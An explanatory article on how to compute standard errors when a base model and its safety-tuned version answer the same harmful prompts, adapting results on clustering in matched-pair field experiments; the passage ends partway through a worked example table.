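# Standard errors when two AI models answer the same prompts: clustering by prompt and the precision of safety comparisons

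## Comparing two models on the same prompts

To measure how much safer a language model has become after training to refuse harmful requests, developers often give the original and trained models the same list of harmful prompts and count each model's unsafe answers. The difference between the two counts is an estimate, because another list of prompts, or a second run through the same list, would give a somewhat different number. The standard error is the usual measure of this uncertainty. It is harder to calculate here than in a textbook survey because the answers are not independent. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similarly safe or unsafe, within each model and often across both. Researchers who run field experiments on matched pairs of villages or schools face a similar problem, and a common way of handling it there overstates the precision of their results.

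### A small example

In this example, evaluators give the same five prompts, each asking for help with something harmful, to a base model and a safety-tuned version of it. "Base model" here means the model that the safety tuning started from, even if it had already had a good deal of other training. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt on the first try and comply on the second. The evaluators therefore collect K answers, or completions, from each model on each prompt. Here K is 4. A judge, usually another language model working from written criteria, marks each completion as unsafe if it gives real help with the harmful request and as safe otherwise. The numbers below are invented.

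| Prompt | Base model: unsafe completions out of 4 | Safety-tuned model: unsafe completions out of 4 | Difference in unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | −25 points |
| B | 3 | 1 | −50 points |
| C | 1 | 0 | −25 points |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | −20 points |

The unsafe rate, the share of completions that the judge marks unsafe, is 40% for the base model and 20% for the tuned one. We are interested in the difference, 20 percentage points. Real evaluations have the same layout on a larger scale. For example, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses eight completions on each of 200 harmful prompts from a small reasoning model and from several retrained versions of it.

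The terms "pair", "unit" and "observation" come from field experiments. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar, 2019) describes experiments in which researchers match villages into pairs, treat one village in each pair, and measure outcomes for individual villagers. In those experiments, a pair is two villages, a unit is one village, and an observation is one villager. In an evaluation, a pair is one prompt answered by both models, a unit is one model's completions on one prompt, and an observation is a single completion. The number of pairs, P, is 5 in the example, so there are 10 units and 40 completions.

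### Standard errors, intervals and false positives

If the evaluators repeated the whole comparison many times, with new prompts of the same kind and new completions each time, the measured differences would scatter around the true one. The standard error estimates the typical size of that scatter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of it: which prompts happen to be chosen, and which completions a model happens to produce on them. Someone who cares only about the five prompts in the table can ignore the first source, but safety evaluators rarely can, because users will send other prompts. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) therefore treats the questions in a test as a draw from an unseen "question universe" and aims to estimate the average over that universe.

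For n independent observations the standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the observations divided by the square root of n. When each observation is either 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe), and the rate is p, this comes to √(p(1 − p)/n). For the base model that gives √(0.4 × 0.6/20), or about 11 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from about 19% to 61%. If the standard error is right and the sample is large enough, intervals built in this way contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. (Twenty completions are too few for the approximation to be good, but the arithmetic is the same for twenty thousand.)

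Readers mostly use the interval around a difference to check whether it includes zero, and they call the difference statistically significant if it does not. The false positive rate is how often this happens when the two models are equally safe. With a correct 95% interval, it is 5%. If the standard error is understated by a third, which is hard to notice in a table of results, the rate rises to about 19%.

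### Completions come in clusters

The 11 points above assume that completions are independent, which the table contradicts. All four of the base model's completions on prompt A are unsafe, and none of its completions on D or E are. From one completion on a prompt, you can guess the other three fairly well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how models pick up bad behaviour in training, attributes this to what completions on one prompt share, namely the prompt's difficulty, its topic and whatever influence it has on the model.

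In real safety data, a model's answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 answers to each of 876 harmful prompts from Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness in the sampling. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance, and 83% were refusals. If every answer had been an independent draw from that overall mix, only 2% to 3% of prompts would have received the same label all 20 times, but 68% did. Labels varied mostly on a minority of borderline prompts, many of them requests for copyrighted text.

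Statisticians deal with this by sorting observations into clusters. The standard error then allows observations in the same cluster to be correlated in any pattern, but treats observations in different clusters as independent. Ignoring clusters distorts the standard error by an amount that depends on their size and the correlation within them. In the simplest case, where each cluster has M equally correlated observations, the true variance (the square of the standard error) is 1 + (M − 1)ρ times what the formula for independent data gives, where ρ is the correlation (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). When M is large, even a small positive ρ can make that formula understate the variance substantially.

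For the base model in the example, the correct calculation uses the five prompt-level rates of 100%, 75%, 25%, 0% and 0%. Their average is also 40%, but its standard error is about 20 points instead of 11. Collecting more completions per prompt would help only up to a limit, because n observations with pairwise correlation ρ never carry more information than 1/ρ independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 in a related problem, where one model rates the same item repeatedly. At those correlations, ten ratings carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

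A pooled standard error treats every completion as independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's summary, Miller (2024) warns against using it whenever evaluators sample several answers per question. The warning is straightforward for a single model's unsafe rate, because positive correlation between completions of the same prompt makes the pooled interval too narrow.

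### Why a difference can be more certain than its parts

A difference between two models' scores is more informative when both models answer the same prompts. Wang illustrates this with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence of a difference in ability.

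In the table, too, the base model's unsafe rates range from 0% to 100% across prompts, but the differences between the models range only from 0 to 50 points. Both models give unsafe answers to prompt A and neither does to prompts D and E, so subtracting one model's rate from the other's removes much of the effect of the prompt itself. In Miller's algebra, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how far the two models' rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. An unpaired standard error leaves out the covariance term. This is correct for two models that answered separate lists of prompts, but with a shared list it makes the standard error too large whenever the covariance is positive.

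*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots mention particular people, shows both effects in one dataset. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. For comparisons between groups of prompts, the study widened its uncertainty estimates to account for clustering. In one comparison between query languages, this multiplied the variance by 3.83, which nearly doubled the standard error. The study made no such adjustment when comparing models, because every model had answered every prompt and widening the estimates would have been a correction "in the wrong direction". A paired safety comparison is of this second kind. Similarity among one model's completions for the same prompt raises the standard error, while similarity between the two models' results lowers it. A pooled standard error ignores both, so it can be too large, as in the invented example, or too small.

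How much of the prompt-to-prompt variation cancels out depends on how alike the two models are. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models on popular tests, which mostly measure knowledge and skill. Related models probably agree more on safety prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 509 of 6,000 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one of seven models. Only 18 drew one from all seven, while 43 drew one from all three models in Google's Gemma family and from no other model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models that shared a base model and differed only in the order of their later training examples. Their per-prompt rates of failing to refuse correlated at 0.984 on average, after correction for sampling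 noise.

Neither study compares a base model with its own safety-tuned version. Using the same prompts could improve precision less in that case, because safety tuning is meant to change the answers. If the tuned model refuses nearly everything, its rate is close to zero on every prompt, so the two models share little variation across prompts that could cancel when their rates are subtracted.

### Regression and the level of clustering

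Researchers often obtain the difference and its standard error together, from a regression. Each completion is one row of data. Y is 1 if the completion is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and T is 1 if it came from the safety-tuned model and 0 if it came from the base model:

Y = α + β·T + γₚ + ε

The coefficient β is the difference in unsafe rates, and ε is what the other terms don't explain. The terms γₚ are prompt fixed effects, a separate intercept for each prompt p, so the regression compares the two models within prompts. (One γₚ must be set to zero, or α dropped, for the equation to have a single solution.) The simpler version omits the γₚ and uses one intercept, α, for the whole dataset. As long as both models give K completions on every prompt, the two versions give the same β, which is −20 points in the example. They leave different variation in ε, which is used to calculate the standard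 error.

Fixed effects absorb each prompt's overall difficulty, but MacKinnon and colleagues caution that they remove the clustering problem only if the shared influence moves every observation in the cluster by the same amount. Prompt B doesn't meet that condition. The base model's rate is 75% and the tuned model's is 25%, so they average 50%, and a 20-point effect centered on that average gives predictions of 60% and 40%. Because the tuning worked unusually well on this prompt, the base model's completions average 15 points above their prediction and the tuned model's 15 points below. The fixed effect cannot absorb these opposite gaps because it shifts both predictions equally.

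So the researcher still has to choose a level of clustering, with or without fixed effects.

| Level | What goes into one cluster | Clusters in the example | What counts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | A single completion | 40 | Every completion |
| Unit | One model's completions on one prompt | 10 | The two models' completions on the same prompt |
| Pair | Both models' completions on one prompt | 5 | Different prompts |
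| Prompt family | Both models' completions on all prompts derived from one original | 4, if D were a translation of E | Prompts with different originals |

The last level matters when a test contains translations or paraphrases of its own prompts. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version on 20 tasks, each in several wordings. They put both models' answers to all wordings of a task in one cluster, which gave 20 clusters for 1,680 completions.

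Clustering at too fine a level ignores real correlation, which makes the standard error too small in most regressions. Clustering at too coarse a level is a less serious mistake when there are many clusters, but with few clusters the standard error becomes unreliable and is often too small as well. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the right level depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatment, not only on whether outcomes are correlated.

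When two models answer the same prompts, clustering standard errors by unit, meaning one model's completions on one prompt, can be misleading. It allows for the resemblance among those completions but treats the two models' results on the same prompt as unrelated. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar showed that in a regression with pair fixed effects, clustering by unit gives an estimated variance about half as large as clustering by pair, which is far too small. Without the fixed effects, clustering by unit more often overstates the variance. The downward bias therefore comes from combining fixed effects with clusters that are too small. A safety comparison can also have a poor interval for other reasons, such as pooling its completions or ignoring that the prompts were shared.

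How much more precise is a safety comparison when both models answer the same prompts? Do the safety comparisons that developers and researchers publish have the same bias as the field experiments?

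## The field experiments in which the bias was found

A new clinic serves a whole village, so researchers who want to know how it affects individual villagers have to decide at random which villages get one. This makes their estimates less precise, because villages differ in wealth, health and schooling, and in a study of fifty villages most of the better-off ones may end up in the same group by chance. Many researchers therefore match similar villages into pairs and then flip a coin to decide which village in each pair gets the clinic.

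In *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009), Imai, King and Nall argued that researchers should use pair matching "whenever feasible". They were evaluating Seguro Popular, a public health insurance program that Mexico was introducing in stages. They paired more than 100 areas, each served by a local clinic or hospital, on demographics, poverty, education and health facilities. One randomly chosen area in each pair got early funding for its clinics and a drive to enroll families. A survey of more than 32,000 households then measured health spending. They also showed that the standard error usually recommended for such experiments was invalid, and replaced it with one based on how much the difference between treated and untreated areas varies from pair to pair.

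Most economists instead ran a regression with pair fixed effects and clustered the standard errors by village. *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (Bai, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) traces the fixed effects to earlier practical advice, including that of *In Pursuit of Balance* (Bruhn and McKenzie, 2009), which found in simulations that ignoring the pairs in the analysis makes standard errors too large on average. Clustering by village follows a widely taught rule, to cluster at the level of randomization. In *Why I am now more cautious*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, McKenzie recalled thinking that Abadie and colleagues' paper on clustering had finally settled the question in favor of that rule.

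De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar looked for the combination in the 50 field experiments that the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published from 2014 to 2018. In eleven of them, researchers had randomized villages, schools or similar units within pairs or within small groups averaging ten units or fewer. Four of the eleven used pairs, and de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar found four more paired trials in the American Economic Association's trial registry. The median paired trial had 27 pairs and 112 observations per unit. All eight paired trials clustered by unit. Six included pair fixed effects in every regression, one included them in some regressions, and one never did. All seven trials with small groups also clustered by unit, and six included a fixed effect for each group.

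### Why the variance comes out at half

Suppose N villagers are surveyed in each village. Let Dₚ be the treated village's average outcome minus the untreated village's in pair p. The estimated effect, β, is then the average of the Dₚ over all P pairs.

With pair fixed effects, the regression predicts that the treated village will be β/2 above the average of its pair and the untreated village β/2 below it. The villages are actually Dₚ/2 above and below it, so the average residual is (Dₚ − β)/2 in the treated village and −(Dₚ − β)/2 in the untreated one. These are equal and opposite because the fixed effect makes the residuals in each pair add up to zero.

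In an invented example, 80% of children attend school in a pair's treated village and 50% in its untreated village, and the average effect over all pairs is 10 points. The pair's average is 65%, so the regression predicts 70% for the treated village and 60% for the untreated one. The residuals average +10 points in the treated village and −10 in the untreated one.

The usual formula for a clustered variance uses these residuals in four steps:

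1. Multiply each observation's residual by its treatment status, measured from the average of the pair. This is +½ for a treated villager and −½ for an untreated one.
2. Add up the products within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total, and add up the squares.
4. Divide by a number that doesn't depend on the clustering, here (PN/2)².

In step 2, the treated village's total is N × ½ × (Dₚ − β)/2. The untreated village's total is N × (−½) × (−(Dₚ − β)/2), which is the same because the minus signs cancel. With 100 children in each village of the invented pair, both totals are 500.

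The level of clustering matters only in step 3. If each village is its own cluster, the pair contributes 500² + 500² = 500,000. If the pair is one cluster, it contributes (500 + 500)² = 1,000,000. The same thing happens in every pair, whatever the numbers, because two equal totals s give 2s² when squared separately and 4s² when added first. After the division in step 4, the two variances are:

- clustering by pair: (1/P²) × Σ(Dₚ − β)²
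- clustering by unit: half of that

Clustering by unit thus counts the same information twice. Within a pair, the treated village's average residual determines the untreated village's, but the formula counts them as independent measurements. McKenzie explains this by counting coin flips. An experiment with 54 villages in 27 pairs has only 27 random assignments, because choosing one village for treatment leaves its partner untreated.

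De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar noted a related result from 1948 in an earlier version of their paper. Neyman and Scott showed that when each person has two measurements and a separate mean, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance converges to half the true value as the number of people grows.

The factor of one half follows arithmetically from the two units in a pair having the same number of observations. It doesn't depend on how closely villagers in the same village resemble one another, on the number of pairs, or on how the treatment was assigned. In any pair, the ratio of the two variances is the sum of the squares of the two units' shares of the observations. Equal shares give ¼ + ¼ = ½. If one village has twice as many villagers as the other, the ratio is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, which is still close to a half. The pair would have to be very lopsided for the problem to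 go away. At nine to one, the ratio is 0.82.

### From half the variance to 16.5% false positives

The t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers call an effect significant if its t-statistic is beyond 1.96 in either direction. Halving the variance divides the standard error by √2, or about 1.41, and so multiplies the t-statistic by 1.41. A t-statistic that should be 1.39 is therefore inflated to about 1.96, the threshold for significance. Chance alone produces values beyond 1.39 in either direction about 16.5% of the time, so a test that should give one false positive in twenty gives about one in six. A nominal 95% confidence interval is also 29% too narrow and contains the true effect only about 83% of the time.

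De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar checked this prediction on data from an experiment in Morocco, in which Crépon and colleagues matched 162 villages into 81 pairs and offered microcredit in one village of each pair. Surveyors interviewed between 13 and 58 people per village, 34 on average, and the study reported effects on 82 outcomes such as income and access to credit. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar kept everyone's recorded outcomes but randomly reassigned which village in each pair counted as treated, 1,000 times for each outcome. The simulated treatment could not have affected anybody, so every significant result among the 82,000 regressions was a false positive. They repeated this with random subsets of the pairs, and with villages cut down (or occasionally padded) to a fixed number of people.

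| Clustering | Pair fixed effects | 81 pairs, actual village sizes | 20 pairs, actual village sizes | 81 pairs, 10 people per village | 81 pairs, 5 people per village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By pair | Yes | 5.2% | 5.6% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| By pair | No | 5.3% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| By unit | Yes | 17.0% | 18.4% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| By unit | No | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The third row shows the combination that most of the surveyed trials used. Its false positive rate with the full data was 17.0%, close to the predicted 16.5%. The real villages differ in size, so the agreement also suggests that moderate differences in size do little to weaken the result. Clustering by pair kept the rate near 5% with or without fixed effects. The third row's rate is lower in the last column because of a software adjustment that becomes important when units are small.

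Clustering by pair, like other forms of clustering, gives less reliable standard errors when there are few clusters. In the simulations it performed well down to 20 pairs, but below that it understated the variance. It also did somewhat worse when village sizes were very unequal. With 20 pairs and villages ranging from five people to their full size, the false positive rate was about 7%. The threshold of 20 is therefore a rule of thumb from one dataset. McKenzie was more cautious and described inference with fewer than about 40 pairs as an open question. Three of the eight surveyed trials had fewer than 20 pairs (5, 14 and 19).

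For small experiments, the usual alternative is a randomization test. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the treated and untreated labels within pairs, recalculates the test statistic, and counts how often the shuffled data give a result as extreme as the real one. In their 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues proved that a test of this kind has a false positive rate of at most 5% for any number of pairs, if the hypothesis being tested is that treatment leaves the whole distribution of outcomes unchanged. For the weaker hypothesis that the average effect is zero, the guarantee holds only as the number of pairs grows. In their simulations, the test controlled false positives more reliably than the other methods they tried and had similar power to detect real effects.

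### What happened to the published results

Data were public for four of the eight paired trials. One was the Moroccan study, and the other three tested laptops for children in Peru, financial education in Brazilian high schools, and eyeglasses for primary school pupils in rural China. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar re-estimated 294 regressions from these papers with the original control variables, changing only the level of clustering.

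| Regressions | Number | Unit-clustered variance divided by pair-clustered variance (average) | Significant when clustered by unit | Significant when clustered by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, with pair fixed effects | 240 | 0.55 | 110 | 74 |
| Public data, without pair fixed effects | 54 | 1.18 | 31 | 36 |
| No public data, with pair fixed effects | 131 | not available | 51 | 34 (predicted) |

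In the 240 regressions with fixed effects, a third of the significant results disappeared. The average ratio of 0.55 matches the theory's prediction for pairs of moderately unequal size. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar had no data to re-analyze for the 131 regressions in the last row, which come from three other papers. They instead scaled up the published variances by the average correction from the first group. The fall from 51 to 34 is therefore an extrapolation and adds little independent evidence.

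Some of the 36 results that lost significance in the first row may well be real, since the estimated effects stayed the same. When the variance exactly doubles, a result remains significant only if its original t-statistic was at least 2.77, so the results that lost significance were those that had looked moderately secure. They also come from a few trials that each measured many related outcomes, so they amount to far fewer than 36 independent cases. Still, the error was large enough to change what readers would have concluded from these papers.

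Pairing can still be a good design. The bias affects an experiment's reported precision, while its actual precision depends on the design and the data. Many researchers who ran paired experiments therefore overestimated the precision of their results. But Bai showed in *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) that a suitable form of pairing gives the smallest expected squared error among stratified designs, and de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar accept that result.

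McKenzie nevertheless came to prefer groups of four similar units, two treated and two untreated. One reason is that people and villages drop out of studies. In the example on Development Impact, 100 pairs lose 40 of their 200 members, but discarding every incomplete pair removes 60 in total, because some pairs lose only one member. A regression with pair fixed effects discards incomplete pairs automatically, since a village whose partner has dropped out has no comparison within its pair. *Don't Drop the Singletons* (2026) discusses how to analyze such data efficiently when dropout is unrelated to the rest of the experiment.

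The clustering problem is smaller in larger groups, where one unit's assignment depends less on another's, but it doesn't disappear. In simulations with group fixed effects and clustering by unit, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar found false positive rates of 7.9% with five units per group and 6.2% with ten. They recommend clustering by group whenever groups have ten units or fewer and each unit has many observations.

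### Without fixed effects, the bias usually reverses

In the last row of the simulation table, clustering by unit without fixed effects has the opposite problem. Its false positive rate was only 1.4%, which means that the intervals are too wide and real effects go undetected.

Without fixed effects, the residuals measure how far each village lies from the average of all villages with the same treatment status, so a prosperous pair has two positive residuals instead of two that cancel. Call the treated village's average residual aₚ and the untreated village's bₚ. The two variances become:

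- clustering by unit: (1/P²) × Σ(aₚ² + bₚ²)
- clustering by pair: (1/P²) × Σ(aₚ − bₚ)²

The second line is the same as before, because aₚ − bₚ equals Dₚ − β. Pair clustering therefore gives the same answer with or without fixed effects, as long as the units have equal sizes. The first line is larger than the second by 2aₚbₚ for each pair (before dividing by P²). If the matching worked, villages that do well tend to have partners that do well, so these products are mostly positive. Clustering by unit then overstates the variance because it leaves out the covariance, as the unpaired standard error does.

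Adding fixed effects to a regression clustered by unit can change the standard error from too large to too small without changing the estimated effect. A reader who knows only that a study "clustered by village" can't tell whether its standard errors are too large or too small.

The reversal is a tendency that depends on how well the villages are matched. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar show that the expected gap between the two variances is proportional to the difference between two covariances, each between the outcomes villages would have with treatment and those they would have without it. The first is the covariance across pairs, and the second is the covariance within pairs. Good matching makes the first large and the second small. If paired villages were no more alike than unpaired ones, the gap could vanish or change sign.

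Bruhn and McKenzie had already found in simulations that researchers who matched units into pairs but ignored the pairs in the analysis usually had less power than if they had not matched at all. The exception was matching on variables that don't predict the outcome. In individual experiments, however, a significant effect could still become insignificant once the regression included the pairs.

### With one observation per unit, the software repairs it

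In their simulations, Bruhn and McKenzie also found the correct false positive rate with pair fixed effects and no clustering. This seems to conflict with de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar's result, but both are right because Bruhn and McKenzie assigned treatment to individual people or firms. Each unit then has one observation, so clustering by unit is the same as not clustering, and a routine correction happens to fix the bias.

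The correction is the degrees-of-freedom adjustment. Every coefficient that a regression estimates makes it fit the data a little more closely, which shrinks the residuals. To compensate, statistical software multiplies the variance by (n − 1)/(n − k), where n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients. (Stata's standard regression command and a common R package also multiply it by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, but this is close to 1 unless clusters are few.)

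With one observation per unit, there are 2P observations and P + 1 coefficients, one for each pair and one for the treatment. The adjustment factor is therefore (2P − 1)/(P − 1), or almost exactly 2, which cancels the halving of the unit-clustered variance. But it also doubles the pair-clustered variance, which was already correct, so a 5% test based on that variance would give false positives less than 1% of the time. In these experiments, researchers should either cluster by unit and keep the adjustment, or cluster by pair and turn it off.

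With N observations per unit, the factor is roughly 2N/(2N − 1), and it fades quickly:

| Observations per unit | Adjustment factor | Adjusted unit-clustered variance, as a share of the unadjusted pair-clustered variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 53% |
| 112 (median of the surveyed trials) | 1.004 | 50% |

With five observations per unit, a variance estimate that is 56% of the correct value implies a false positive rate of about 14%, which matches the 13.9% in the Moroccan simulations. With pair clustering and fixed effects, the adjustment increased a variance estimate that did not need to be larger, which explains why the false positive rate there was only 3.6%.

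De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar recommend that researchers with fewer than ten observations per unit cluster by pair and leave out the adjustment, as some commands do by default. With more than ten, researchers can cluster by pair without worrying about whether the adjustment is applied. Of the four papers with public data, three used a command that applies the adjustment and one did not. Recalculating a published standard error therefore requires knowing the software command as well as the level of clustering.

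### When effects differ between pairs

Clustering by pair isn't exactly right either, because it can overstate the error. Suppose the two villages in every pair were identical. It would make no difference which of them got the treatment, so the estimate of the average effect in these villages would contain no error. But if the treatment helped some pairs more than others, the differences Dₚ would still vary, and the pair-clustered standard error would be positive.

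In general, after a small correction for the number of pairs, the expected pair-clustered variance equals the true variance plus

(1/(P(P − 1))) × Σ(τₚ − τ)²

where τₚ is the true average effect in pair p and τ is the average over all pairs. The extra term is zero if the effect is the same everywhere and positive otherwise. Imai and colleagues had proved nearly the same formula for units of equal size, and de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar extended the conclusion to unequal ones. Pair clustering is therefore conservative, meaning that its intervals are either right or too wide once there are enough pairs.

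De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar require the test to keep false positives at or below 5% whatever the pattern of effects. Clustering by pair does this in large samples, and clustering by unit with fixed effects doesn't. The halved variance from unit clustering could still be correct if effects varied enough to make the pair-clustered variance twice the true one. But that would be a coincidence, and researchers can't verify it from one outcome per village, because they never see the same village both with and without treatment.

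How much pair clustering overshoots depends on which villages the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The formula above assumes that only the villages in the study are of interest and that the coin flips are the only source of chance. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar defend this assumption by noting that only one of the fifteen trials in their survey drew its units from a larger population. The others used volunteers or convenient locations.

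Bai and colleagues assumed in 2022 that the villages are a random sample from a larger population, and asked about the average effect in that population. Differences in effects between villages then cause real uncertainty, because another sample would contain different villages. Pair clustering still overstates the uncertainty in general, but by less. The method measures the variation in effects from P pairs, while the estimate averages over 2P separately sampled villages.

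Abadie and Imbens in 2008, and Bai, Romano and Shaikh in 2021, proposed variance estimators that try to remove the excess by comparing neighboring pairs. If two pairs contain similar villages, the treatment probably has similar effects in both, so the gap between their treated-minus-control differences is mostly noise. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar calculated both estimators for the regressions in their survey and found them no smaller, on average, than the pair-clustered variance. Their simulations also suggested that tests based on these estimators need a couple of hundred pairs to be reliable, compared with about 20 for pair clustering.

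The simulations in *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials* also showed little gain from the adjusted test. The ordinary paired t-test, which uses the spread of the pair differences, mostly had a false positive rate close to 5%. In one of the more noticeable exceptions, its rate was 3.9%, against 5.4% for the adjusted test. Bai acknowledged in the paper that the ordinary test could be the better choice for a convenience sample with few pairs.

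Bai, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *A New Design-Based Variance Estimator for Finely Stratified Experiments*, returned to the assumption of a fixed set of units and developed an estimator that compares neighboring groups. On average, it too may overstate the variance but doesn't understate it, and it overstates it less than the standard formula does when neighboring groups respond similarly to treatment. They also proved that, under mild conditions, large-sample confidence intervals of the usual form are valid only if the variance estimate isn't too small on average. The halved variance fails that requirement when effects are constant. The dispute in this later work is over how much pair clustering overstates the uncertainty, and the factor of one half still holds.

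The factor of one half doesn't depend on random assignment, but the proofs that clustering by pair gives accurate or conservative standard errors assume that a coin flip assigns treatment within each pair. An AI evaluation has no such coin flip, because both models answer every prompt. Its randomness comes from the choice of prompts and the sampling of completions.

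## The same calculation for two AI models

Without random assignment, the case for treating each prompt as one cluster has to rest on how the evaluators chose the prompts.

### Prompts as a sample

In the 2022 final version of their paper on clustering, Abadie and colleagues give two reasons to cluster. One is that the chance of treatment depended on the cluster, as when a whole village gets a clinic. The other is that researchers sampled clusters first and then observations within them. Correlation within a cluster isn't a reason by itself. If researchers draw workers at random and randomize each one into or out of job training, clustering by industry makes the standard error too large, no matter how similar workers in the same industry are.

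The sampling reason applies to an evaluation, because evaluators take perhaps 100 harmful prompts out of the countless ones users might send, then draw K completions from each model on each prompt. The assignment reason doesn't apply, because every prompt gets the same split, with half its completions from each model. This two-stage sampling framework, which comes from survey research, suits a list of prompts much better than it suits much of economics. Abadie and colleagues argue that it fits badly there because the data often cover every cluster of interest, such as all the US states.

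If the prompts are a sample, the case for clustering by pair is short. For each prompt, let D be the tuned model's observed unsafe rate minus the base model's. When the prompts are independent draws from a population, the values of D are independent draws too, and the estimated effect β is their average. The variance of an average of P independent draws is Var(D)/P, and the spread of the observed values estimates it. Pair clustering performs this calculation: (1/P²) × Σ(D − β)². (Dividing by P(P − 1) instead of P² removes a small downward bias, which hardly matters with 100 prompts.)

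D varies from prompt to prompt for two reasons. Let p be the base model's true unsafe rate on a prompt, meaning the share of unsafe completions it would give if evaluators sampled it forever, and let q be the tuned model's. The variance of the estimated difference is then

(1/P) × [Var(p − q) + A/K]

where Var is the variance across prompts and A is the average over prompts of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The first term exists because tuning helps more on some prompts than on others, and the second because completions are partly random. Miller splits a single model's score in the same way, into variation between questions and variation within them. Collecting more completions shrinks only the second term.

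Pair clustering can overstate the uncertainty with a fixed set of villages, but not here, because the first term belongs in the standard error. Imai and colleagues proved the corresponding result for experiments. Their estimator, which uses the spread of the pair differences, is unbiased when the pairs are a random sample, even if effects vary.

Bai and colleagues found that some overstatement remains when researchers sample villages one at a time and match them afterwards. That problem doesn't arise here because each sampled prompt comes with both models' answers, so no matching is needed.

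With prompt fixed effects, the unit-clustered variance is still half the pair-clustered variance, by the same arithmetic as for villages. The pair-clustered variance is now correct for any pattern of effects, so the unit-clustered variance is half the true variance before any software adjustment. The factor of one half is exact as long as both models give K completions on every prompt.

### Which prompts the conclusion covers

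Nobody can tell from the results whether a list of prompts is a sample or the whole population of interest. In the 2017 draft of their paper, Abadie and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 clusters. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They repeatedly drew about 1% of the people at random, with treatment assigned person by person. Unclustered 95% intervals contained the true average 95% of the time. Clustered intervals were several times wider and almost always contained it. But the same data could have come from 100 clusters drawn at random from 1,000, and then the clustered intervals would have been right and the unclustered ones wrong.

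Clustering can make standard errors much too large when the data include every cluster. The 2022 version estimates the relationship between college attendance and earnings for 2.6 million people in the US census, with a fixed effect for each state. Clustering by state gives a standard error of 0.0276. A new method that accounts for having every state in the data gives 0.0014, about a twentieth as much. The gap is large partly because each state contributes tens of thousands of people. It would be much smaller with ten completions per prompt.

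An evaluator might care only about the prompts on the list, for example if a customer's contract specifies a fixed acceptance test. Only the completions are then random. In an intermediate case, the 100 prompts are a random fifth of a bank of 500, and the evaluator cares only about the bank. Abadie and colleagues show that the correct variance is then a weighted average, with one fifth of the weight on the variance for a fully observed population and four fifths on the clustered variance.

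A more serious objection is that hardly anyone draws safety prompts at random. Researchers write them, collect them from users or take them from older tests. Imai and colleagues had this problem in Mexico, where they could use only those of the country's 12,824 areas in which the government accepted random assignment. They suggested that a reasonable target might be similar areas "from which our clusters could plausibly have been randomly drawn". An evaluator can likewise define the population as the prompts that the same writers might have produced under the same instructions. The standard error then covers chance variation in which prompts they produced, but not the risk that they left out a whole type of request.

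This defense is imperfect, but treating the list of prompts as fixed doesn't solve the problem either. That gives a narrower interval, but the interval only applies to the prompts on the list, and most readers of a safety evaluation want to know how the model will behave on other prompts.

Prompt fixed effects would make clustering unnecessary only if the tuning had the same effect on every prompt, as the 2017 draft by Abadie and colleagues shows. The effect can't be the same on every prompt if the base model already refuses some prompts every time, because any reduction in the average unsafe rate must come from the other prompts.

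### A worked example

In this invented evaluation, both models give ten completions on each of 100 prompts.

| Number of prompts | Base model: unsafe completions per prompt | Safety-tuned model: unsafe completions per prompt | Difference in unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | −50 points |
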